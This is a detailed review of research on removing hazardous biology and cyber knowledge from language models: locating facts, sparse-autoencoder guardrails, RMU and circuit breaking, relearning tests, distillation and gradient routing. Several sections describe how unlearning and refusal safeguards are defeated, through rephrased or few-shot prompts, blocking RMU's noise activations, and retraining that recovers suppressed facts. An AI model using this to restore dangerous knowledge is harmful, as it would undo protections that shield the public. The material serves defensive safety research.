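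The recovery result is again better evidence that tracing is weak than that lookup editing is strong, because editing random parts or the whole model did almost as well as lookup editing. The researchers also edited more varied facts from Meng and colleagues' dataset. Lookup editing again held up best in multiple-choice questions, but no more than 7% of those facts returned under any method, so the recovery test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

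The lookup layers are also a substantial part of the model. For one set of 16 varied facts, the lookup parts contained about 1.1 billion weights, more than a tenth of the network. Those weights must also help recall many other facts. Naming an athlete's sport takes only one step, and nobody has shown that a capability like planning an experiment, which draws on many facts and skills, has a comparable lookup stage.

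### Facts placed in known weights

Researchers can't directly check whether they have found the weights that store a fact in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where the model stored it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location beforehand. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a randomly chosen 5% of the weights, and let the text about each group change only that group's weights.

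They then applied three unlearning methods to make the models forget some of these people and checked which weights had changed. They scored each method by the probability that a weight holding the target information showed more sign of the edit than a weight that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, while a version of unlearning that was given the true locations scored 0.915. The best method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well as that version.

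After further training on other people's details, the model edited at the true locations recovered fewer of the forgotten email addresses. But for phone and driving licence numbers, the model edited with the best ordinary method resisted recovery equally well. Editing the right weights therefore seems to help, but isn't always necessary.

The test was also unusually hard because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the target weights at random, leaving no important layers for a method to find. Facts learned in ordinary training may be more clustered, but they may also be more widespread. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in an ordinary network may not be very localised.

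### Many concepts in the same units

Even when researchers find a unit that matters for a dangerous fact, switching it off may affect unrelated knowledge. This is because of superposition, in which each concept corresponds to a combination of units and these combinations overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues used superposition to explain their toxicity results.

A network with two units could represent three concepts like this:

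| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three combinations are easy to tell apart when a text is about only one of the subjects. But switching off unit 2 to remove cooking would give cooking and football identical activations, so the network could no longer distinguish them, even though the edit wasn't meant to affect football.

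Real models have the same shortage on a much larger scale. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Knowledge Microscope* that Gemma-2-2B has only about 240,000 MLP units but was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. It probably learned more facts than it has units, so it has to use each unit for several facts.

An experiment by Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, supports the idea that this sharing makes removal harder. They trained six models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. For part of the training, they used a form of gradient routing to gather biology knowledge in one part of the network. The longer they used it, the less the models' activations for biology overlapped with those for other subjects.

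They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and one other method, the damage was about four times smaller in the models that separated biology most than in the model trained normally. With the third method it was only 1.3 times smaller, which could be due to chance. The data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the models themselves, though the special training may have changed more than the overlap.

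*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single model. Examples that were easy to unlearn relied on a compact set of internal connections, while difficult ones used a broader set that was harder to remove without damaging other behaviour.

### Separating the concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It learns a long list of features and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few of them:

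activations ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a direction in the activations, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations accurately while using few features at once. In the two-unit example, a successful autoencoder would have three features, one each for medicine, cooking and football. Setting the cooking feature to zero would leave the medicine and football features unchanged.

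Real autoencoders are trained without a list of concepts to find, so researchers have to work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it. They also never reproduce the activations exactly, and the missing part may contain something important.

Features can still be more useful than single units. Chen, Cao and colleagues compared them using facts in two Gemma-2 models. Switching off the most active feature lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of switching off a single unit. Features also responded more selectively to related facts, and another language model could predict their activity much more accurately.

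But the researchers chose features by how active they were, which doesn't show that the features stored the facts. A question about the capital of Ireland presumably activates a feature for Ireland. Switching that feature off would make the answer "Dublin" less likely even if the link between Ireland and Dublin was stored elsewhere.

### Features for hazardous topics

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used sparse autoencoder features to block the knowledge that WMDP tests. Farrell and others had earlier suppressed features that were often active on hazardous text, wherever those features appeared. This damaged the model's other abilities and worked less well than RMU.

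Muhamed and colleagues added a step that decides when to intervene, and called the resulting method a dynamic guardrail. They selected a small number of Gemma-2-2B's features that responded much more strongly to hazardous papers than to ordinary Wikipedia text. Their program measures how much of each prompt activates these features, and forces the features to a large negative value only if that share is unusually high.

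They tested it on the 522 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions that the original model answered correctly with the four options in every order, so the original model scored 100% by design.

| Method | WMDP biology | General questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier feature-based method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrail | 29.6% | 99.3% |

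The guardrail nearly eliminated the model's advantage over guessing and hardly affected its performance on the general questions. However, those questions covered history, computer science, geography and human ageing, and left out ordinary biology, the subject closest to the hazardous material. The model scored 97.6% on human ageing and stayed at 100% on the other subjects. The test shows that the guardrail can separate biology from history, but not that it can separate weapons-related biology from the biology a medical student needs.

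In another experiment, the researchers selected 20 features using only public descriptions of what each one responds to, searching for "Biology" in one case and "Cybersecurity" in the other. A guardrail based on these features still did better than RMU. If features for biology in general are enough to lower the WMDP score, a lower score is not evidence that the model has a separate feature for hazardous biology.

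### Recognising a subject and knowing about it

A feature that is active whenever a text concerns virology may only label the topic. The facts about viruses could be in the weights of many MLP blocks, most of which play no part in producing the label. Rathi and Radford's token filtering shows that a model can have such a label without much of the knowledge, because it left models with little knowledge of medicine whose activations still marked text as medical.

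Muhamed and colleagues justify their choice of features with a mathematical argument that, under strong assumptions, the effect of switching off a feature is proportional to its average squared activation. But a feature that is only a label can have a large effect on the output without containing any facts, because other parts of the model may rely on it. Forcing a feature far below its normal range could also disrupt the model's calculations more generally, lowering the score for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents.

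The guardrail acts only while the model is answering and leaves its weights unchanged, so the knowledge must still be in them. The researchers say that the method doesn't guarantee complete removal. They designed it for models that people use through a company's servers, where the company controls the program running alongside the model. In that setting, stopping a model from using its knowledge may be enough.

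### Comparing filtered and unlearned models

According to *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), the ideal way to recognise missing knowledge in a model is to compare it with a model trained from scratch on text that excludes the subject. Such models are rarely available, so the paper uses a test about fictitious authors, whom no model could have read about, as its example of ignorance.

Suitable models exist for hazardous biology, because O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered, filtered and circuit-broken models. No published study seems to have mapped their internal differences in detail.

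Studies that examine only the unlearned model have reached conflicting conclusions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) measures an internal signal that appears when a model recognises something it has learned. The signal survived instructions to deceive, training to underperform deliberately, and circuit breaking. After unlearning, it fell to the level seen for unknown items, most completely with RMU. This agrees with Li and colleagues' original tests of RMU, in which simple classifiers found little of the unlearned knowledge.

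*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a new output stage to read the activations at each layer of an unlearned model, then tests it on text held back from that training. The new stage recovered much of the supposedly forgotten content across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including WMDP. The study concludes that the methods mainly make the original output stage insensitive to information that is still in the activations.

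Both findings could be correct, because a general signal of recognition might disappear while details remain that a specially trained output stage can find. The new output stage might also have learned some of the content from its own training, since the held-out text covers the same subjects. Repeating the test on a model that was never trained on text about those subjects would help to settle this. If the new stage recovered as much from that model, the information couldn't have come from the model's memory.

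A model's behaviour does not reliably reveal these internal differences. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared models that refused dangerous requests equally often and found that hazardous concepts were more accessible in some models' activations than in others'.

Several studies train an autoencoder on both the original and changed versions of a model, then look for features that only one version has or that the two use differently. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses this approach to predict the side effects of unlearning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the extracted features may not faithfully reflect what is in the model. A feature that seems to have vanished could therefore be a product of the autoencoder.

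The closest thing to a complete comparison comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the unwanted data. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared original, retrained and unlearned versions layer by layer. The early layers were very similar in all three, and most of the changes were in the later layers. Some models unlearned successfully even though their activations didn't match those of the retrained model. If the same is true of language models, an unlearned model could differ internally from a filtered one without keeping any of the unwanted knowledge.

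## Removing knowledge after training

A developer who finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model can try to remove it with a little further training, which takes far less compute than filtering the data and retraining from scratch. Some unlearning methods first locate the knowledge and edit only the weights that seem to hold it. RMU and circuit breaking, two of the best-known methods, instead train the model to process text about the targeted domain differently, without first locating where it stores the facts.

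### How RMU and circuit breaking work

Li and colleagues introduced RMU along with WMDP. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to minimise

loss = (average of ‖h − cu‖² over the forget text) + α × (average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain text)

h is the list of activations that the second copy computes for a token at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the frozen copy's list for the same token. The bars and the small 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. The direction u is random but fixed throughout, c makes the target unusually large, and α sets how much the retain text counts.

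The forget part of the loss pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector. The retain part keeps the activations for other text close to the originals. Later layers therefore receive useless input when the subject is hazardous, so the model tends to write gibberish. Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents as the forget text and Wikipedia articles as the retain text. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

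| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, a general exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

The loss on the general exam is small overall but large in the subjects closest to the forget domain. An earlier version of the method lowered Zephyr's score on introductory virology from 52.4% to 22.9%, but its score on college biology only from 65.3% to 64.6%. When Li and colleagues used the same version to remove knowledge of law, the score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

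Such damage could mean that the model stores neighbouring subjects in the same weights. It could also result from the choice of retain text, since Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects included little that would preserve virology. Li and colleagues also had retain text about general biology, but RMU worked better when the retain text was quite different from the forget text, because training on similar text could restore the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

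In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) replaced RMU's random target. Their method, circuit breaking, trains the model until its activations on unwanted text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. This is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. As in RMU, another part of the loss keeps the activations on retain text close to the originals.

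Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to stop models from giving harmful answers, rather than to remove knowledge. Across many techniques for getting around a model's refusals, Llama-3-8B complied with an average of 38.1% of harmful requests before circuit breaking and 3.8% afterwards. Its scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. A model trained on one category of harm was usually most resistant in that category, so the protection depends on which examples the developer includes.

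### What a low score shows

A low WMDP score shows that a model no longer gives the right answers when someone asks in the usual way. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rephrasing the questions, or adding a few worked examples to the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only from below 10%. An ignorant model would get about 25% on a four-choice test by guessing, so a score below 10% would suggest that the model was disrupted rather than ignorant.

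*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods, including RMU. It concludes that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge that a differently worded prompt can bring back or to damage the model's general abilities.

Researchers have looked directly at what causes the low score after RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note on Zephyr, describes the unlearned model as flooding its activations with "junk" when it reads hazardous text. Blocking most of this junk made the model coherent again and restored about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Blocking junk doesn't teach the model anything, so the knowledge behind the restored score must still have been in the weights. The rest may have been gone, or RMU may have disrupted it in some other way. The survey *LLM Unlearning for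 Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar experiment that restored the full biology score (64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning).

These results also undermine the evidence from simple classifiers, which found almost nothing in the activations of RMU models. A classifier can detect only what the activations contain while the model processes a question. If the junk prevents the model from retrieving a fact, the fact can be missing from the activations but still be in the weights.

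### Relearned or still there

Further training is a more demanding test, but the result depends on what the training text contains. Suppose a model appears to have forgotten that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975. If researchers train it on a sentence that states the year and it then answers correctly, it may just have relearned the fact.

To judge whether an unlearned model recovers a fact quickly when retrained, researchers can compare it with a model that never knew the fact, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Without such a model, they have no baseline for what counts as fast. Slow recovery does not necessarily show that the knowledge is gone, because some unlearning methods deliberately make a model harder to train.

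Another solution is to train on some facts and test on others. A model can't learn that Pac-Man came out in 1980 by training on the year Juan Carlos became king. If it can recall the Pac-Man date again after that training, it must still have had the date stored. This can happen because unlearning suppressed both facts in the same way, so reversing the suppression of one also restores the other. Guo and colleagues' recovery test on athletes used the same logic.

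The test works only if the facts are independent. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of removing the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano from a model that retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The model could then infer the missing fact from the other two. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore counts a fact as forgotten only if the model can't infer it from what it retains. Exact dates are much harder to infer, so they suit a recovery test better.

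### Recovering independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their study on this logic. They define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the right answer to a question, θ is the trained model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, removing the founding date completely would leave the same weights in both cases, apart from chance differences.

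The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. They first removed WMDP questions that overlapped or tested skills, which left 785. They then applied RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text), and an unlearning method that trains the model on wrong answers. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four-fifths of the questions in a sample and tested it on the remaining fifth.

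Accuracy on the test questions returned nearly to its original level. The paper's abstract gives the result as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the full text defines it more precisely:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Giving the original model the same retraining is sensible because practice with the question format might improve any model's score. For all three methods, the recovery rate was always above 88% when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain questions by no more than 5%.

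However, the ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean recovering about 81% of its score above chance. The corrected figure still supports the conclusion that most of the information remained in the weights.

In one test, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of unlearning with RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. They also tested a model that other researchers had treated to resist harmful fine-tuning, and it recovered the forgotten knowledge as well as an untreated model did.

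The result was different for invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for made-up people, then tried to remove the birthdays. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing would recover at least 25%, so those methods had apparently removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to reverse. If so, unlearning tests that use invented people, as many do, may make methods look more reliable than they are. But this was a single dataset, and the result depended on its details. In an earlier version, which accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, retraining recovered the information.

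Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test itself. They let only the first half of the layers learn the birthdays, then let unlearning change only the second half, so the information had to remain in the model. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so retraining alone does not explain the recovery.

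The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact separately, undoing the suppression of one wouldn't release the others. The test also doesn't work for skills because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody can easily split an ability such as coding into independent parts, train on some and test on the rest. We can therefore infer little from the 88% about whether unlearning removes the ability to troubleshoot an experiment.

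### A thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose that knowledge survives because fine-tuning usually leaves an ability intact and adds a "wrapper", a small change that alters how the model uses that ability.

One experiment used small models that counted letters in strings. Researchers took a model that had mainly learned to count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The easiest solution was to keep counting a and add one. When fine-tuning changed the weights slightly, the researchers could restore the old behaviour by switching off just 5 to 15 units. Larger changes sometimes altered the old ability itself.

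A more realistic experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of their stories had a twist, depending on the suppression method, compared with 31% for a model pretrained without twists. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The loss is firmer evidence of this difference, since in the fine-tuned models it quickly fell to a level that models pretrained without twists never reached.

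The wrapper hypothesis fits the RMU results well, but counting letters and adding twists are far simpler than virology. The hypothesis also separates the question of where the wrapper is from the question of where the underlying capability is. The wrapper in the counting models was highly localised, but we cannot infer from this how widely the counting ability was spread.

### Newer methods

More recent unlearning methods are designed to remove the underlying knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) excludes patterns common to many texts when calculating each edit, so that the edit targets what is specific to the unwanted fact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step that targets minor components of the activations, which standard methods leave largely unchanged.

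In one comparison on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a model treated with both methods scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after further training. Variants that targeted other components rose from about 20% to about 37%. Their larger rise is partly because they started below chance, but they also finished more than five points higher, so the added step reduced recovery but did not prevent it.

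*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise reports that knowledge recovers more slowly than after older methods, though faster than in a model retrained without the data. Its test used fictitious authors, and this kind of material may make a method look more effective than it is. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) claims that its method effectively prevented recovery, whereas further training after an older method raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 51%.

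Other researchers need to test claims like this, because a method can resist its inventors' attempts to recover the knowledge and still fail against others. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, some of which were supposed to be robust, by retraining Llama-3-8B models on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and testing them on 255 others. With enough variation in the retraining, none of the methods prevented recovery. The two sets of questions may overlap in content, so some of the apparent recovery could be new learning, but the result agrees with Deeb and Roger's.

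### Moving the behaviour to a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how well any method that works on a model's outputs could remove knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model was their standard for perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions matched almost perfectly.

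When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget domain and addition and subtraction as the retain domain. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even though one still has most of what it needs for the missing ability. Unlike many relearning tests, this one included a model that had never had the ability for comparison, so fast relearning is good evidence that something remained.

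A model that started from random weights and copied the same predictions relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Based on this result, Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability in the ordinary way, then trained a fresh model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model has no old weights that could preserve a suppressed ability, and it learns only what it can infer from the outputs.

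Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one worked with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. The fresh models relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The results were weaker when the unlearned model was a poor teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which the model was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to lose. The best method left 80% and 1.3%.

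Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The copy is undamaged when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. More damage made the removal more durable, but repairing the copy took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched models trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

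English and Korean are unusually easy to separate, and the results on WMDP were less impressive. For WMDP, the researchers started from a copy of Gemma-2-2B with every weight reduced by a quarter, instead of a fresh model. The model consistently recovered the removed knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. Nobody seems to have published a test of the full method, with a fresh model, on proxies for hazardous knowledge.

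### Whether failed unlearning means diffuse storage

These unlearning failures are weak evidence that models spread knowledge too widely for any small edit to remove it, though that may be true. *SoK* attributes the failures to the "entangled, non-linear way" in which models store knowledge across millions or billions of weights.

Failed unlearning doesn't show that knowledge is diffuse. In Deeb and Roger's check, unlearning failed because it could change only the wrong half of the layers, and it would have failed in the same way if all the birthdays had been stored in one layer of the other half. RMU normally changes just three layers, so it leaves any fact stored elsewhere untouched. But its failure doesn't show that the facts are stored elsewhere, because RMU can mask knowledge with noise without erasing it.

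Gradient difference can edit weights throughout a model, so its failure to remove knowledge is harder to attribute to editing the wrong place. But its loss rewards only wrong outputs, which a small change can produce without erasing the underlying knowledge. A model might also store a fact in two compact places. Erasing one copy would leave the fact recoverable from the other, even though a small edit could erase both.

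The success of distillation shows that an unwanted ability can be separated from the rest in a model's outputs, but not that the knowledge behind it is localised in the weights. Training a new model replaces every weight, so distillation can work however widely the knowledge was spread across the old model's weights.

Experiments that vary the model but keep the unlearning method fixed are more informative. Wybitul and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that entanglement makes removal harder, though only in small models and for biology as a whole. It also suggests that developers might do better to influence where a model stores knowledge during training.

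## Training knowledge into a removable part

Before training starts, developers can choose where a model will store its knowledge of a subject. They set aside a small part of the network, let text about that subject change only that part, and switch the part off after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Gradient Routing*.

In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the change that ordinary training would make to each weight by a number, m, that depends on the weight and the text:

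change to weight w from text d = m(w, d) × ordinary change

The text updates the weight as usual if m is 1 and can't change it if m is 0. The model can still use the whole network to predict the text, so it can apply its general knowledge of English to a page about virology without the page altering that knowledge.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. During training, digits from 0 to 4 could affect only the first half of these numbers, and digits from 5 to 9 only the second half. Another network, trained to redraw every digit from the second half alone, succeeded with 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same shape for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, there was no such separation, and a network trained on only five of the digits produced codes that could also be used to redraw the other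 five.

### Absorption

If a filter misses a page about virology, the page trains the whole model. With gradient routing, an unlabelled page may still mostly train the removable part, even though nothing restricts its updates to that part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

They suggest that it happens in three steps. Training on labelled virology text first creates units in the removable part that help to predict such text. That part stays on when the model reads unlabelled virology text, so the same units help to predict that text too. The model then makes smaller errors on it, which leaves the rest of the network with less to learn.

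The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token, limits how strongly that token changes the weights. If the removable part raises the probability of a virology term from 0.1 to 0.9, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the term could have only about a ninth as much influence on the rest of the network.

In one test, the researchers took a language model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its activations. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California" there.

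They also trained a small model on children's stories, treating those that mentioned trees or forests as the forget domain. When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the forget domain than filtering did, though it made the model worse at the other stories. An older method that gives each domain its own MLP blocks worked only when every story had a label. It never sent unlabelled forest stories through the blocks that the researchers later removed, so those blocks could not learn from them.

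### A first test on virology

Cloud and colleagues also tested a model with 0.7 billion weights on the biology papers that accompany WMDP. They chose 20 common tokens related to virology and routed what the model learned from them to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers.

Switching off those units raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially worsened performance on both. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then retrained it on two examples from the biology papers to see how much knowledge came back. The loss was then 0.182 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.032 above it on web text. These increases mean that the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token had fallen by about 17% on the papers and 3% on web text.

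Most of the rise remained (0.171) when the researchers left the 20 chosen tokens out of the calculation, so the model had also become worse at predicting the surrounding text, as one would expect if absorption had occurred. But the repair used web text, which may have helped less with scientific papers on any subject, and a recovery test with only two examples is very weak. Cloud and colleagues also warn that the results depend heavily on which data and which parts of the network the developer chooses.

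### A bilingual model with missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The original method blocked the training signal on its way back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. SGTM calculates every update normally and then discards the unwanted ones. It treats three kinds of text differently:

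| Text | Weights that help to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as retain domain | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The model learns from the retain text to work without the removable part, so switching that part off should do less general damage. The researchers leave most of the text outside the forget domain unlabelled, and a developer could do the same with any text a classifier can't label confidently.

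The researchers first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units. The researchers then left the labels off a growing share of the Spanish stories.

Filtering quickly became less effective, because the model learned Spanish from the stories that the filter missed. At every error rate above zero, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, as intended, but it was also somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but its English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

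To measure how much the rest of the network had learned from unlabelled Spanish, the researchers defined

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the researchers switched off the removable part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is always 1, because the whole model learns from every token the filter misses.

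Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. If the trend continued, missed documents would matter less in larger models, whereas with filtering they are likely to matter more. But all these models are tiny. The true leakage may also be higher than measured, because switching off part of a network can make Spanish words extremely improbable without erasing everything the model knows about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one.

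They also tested for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of a trained model. Spanish text would mainly change the removable part, and English text would mainly change the rest. However, Spanish would change the rest almost as strongly as English would, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of these changes matters more than their size.

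### Biology in Wikipedia

The larger experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. Biology was the forget domain, and articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers added no artificial labelling errors, but the labels were still imperfect, since an article about a disease may be labelled as medicine and still explain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

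They report the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would need only 5% of the training compute to do equally well.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it also lost about 6% in general knowledge and much more in neighbouring subjects. It kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter but far less than the weak one, presumably because the removable part had absorbed some of both.

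The removal held up well against further training. The researchers retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed the equivalent of two-thirds of it to recover, which suggests that most of the knowledge was absent. Some of the resistance could have come from SGTM making the model worse in general, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a level of general knowledge similar to the SGTM model's. The SGTM model then took about as long to recover as the weak-filter model. Its biology improved faster at first, which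 may mean that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

With these settings, the complete model was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. That is a problem for a developer who wants to keep the complete model for trusted biologists and release the version without the removable part. The biology articles could change only a small part of the network, and that part was evidently too small or too isolated to learn the subject properly. Looser settings reduced the complete model's penalty to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty with the part removed to 88%, so the model learned biology better but removing the part was less effective.

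### Several removable parts

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a method for this kind of selective access, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds several small modules to each MLP block, one for each restricted subject. Text about a subject always updates that subject's module, and sometimes also updates the rest of the network so that general weights can learn from it. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, which helps the model work whether modules are on or off.

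They measure performance by compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / total training steps of the ordinary model

The ordinary model is the same size and trains on all the data. If it trains for 10,000 steps and matches another model's loss on virology after 6,000, the other model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is about 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for those they want to remove.

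In practice, even perfect filtering doesn't get close to 0. Roland and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on children's stories, with four restricted topics such as encounters with aliens. They compared GRAM with separately filtered models and two other methods, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) starts from a filtered model and trains a small add-on for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

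| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A filtered model trained without any stories about aliens still scores about 0.78 because most of the words in such stories are ordinary English. GRAM scores almost the same as filtering, while retraining undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect.

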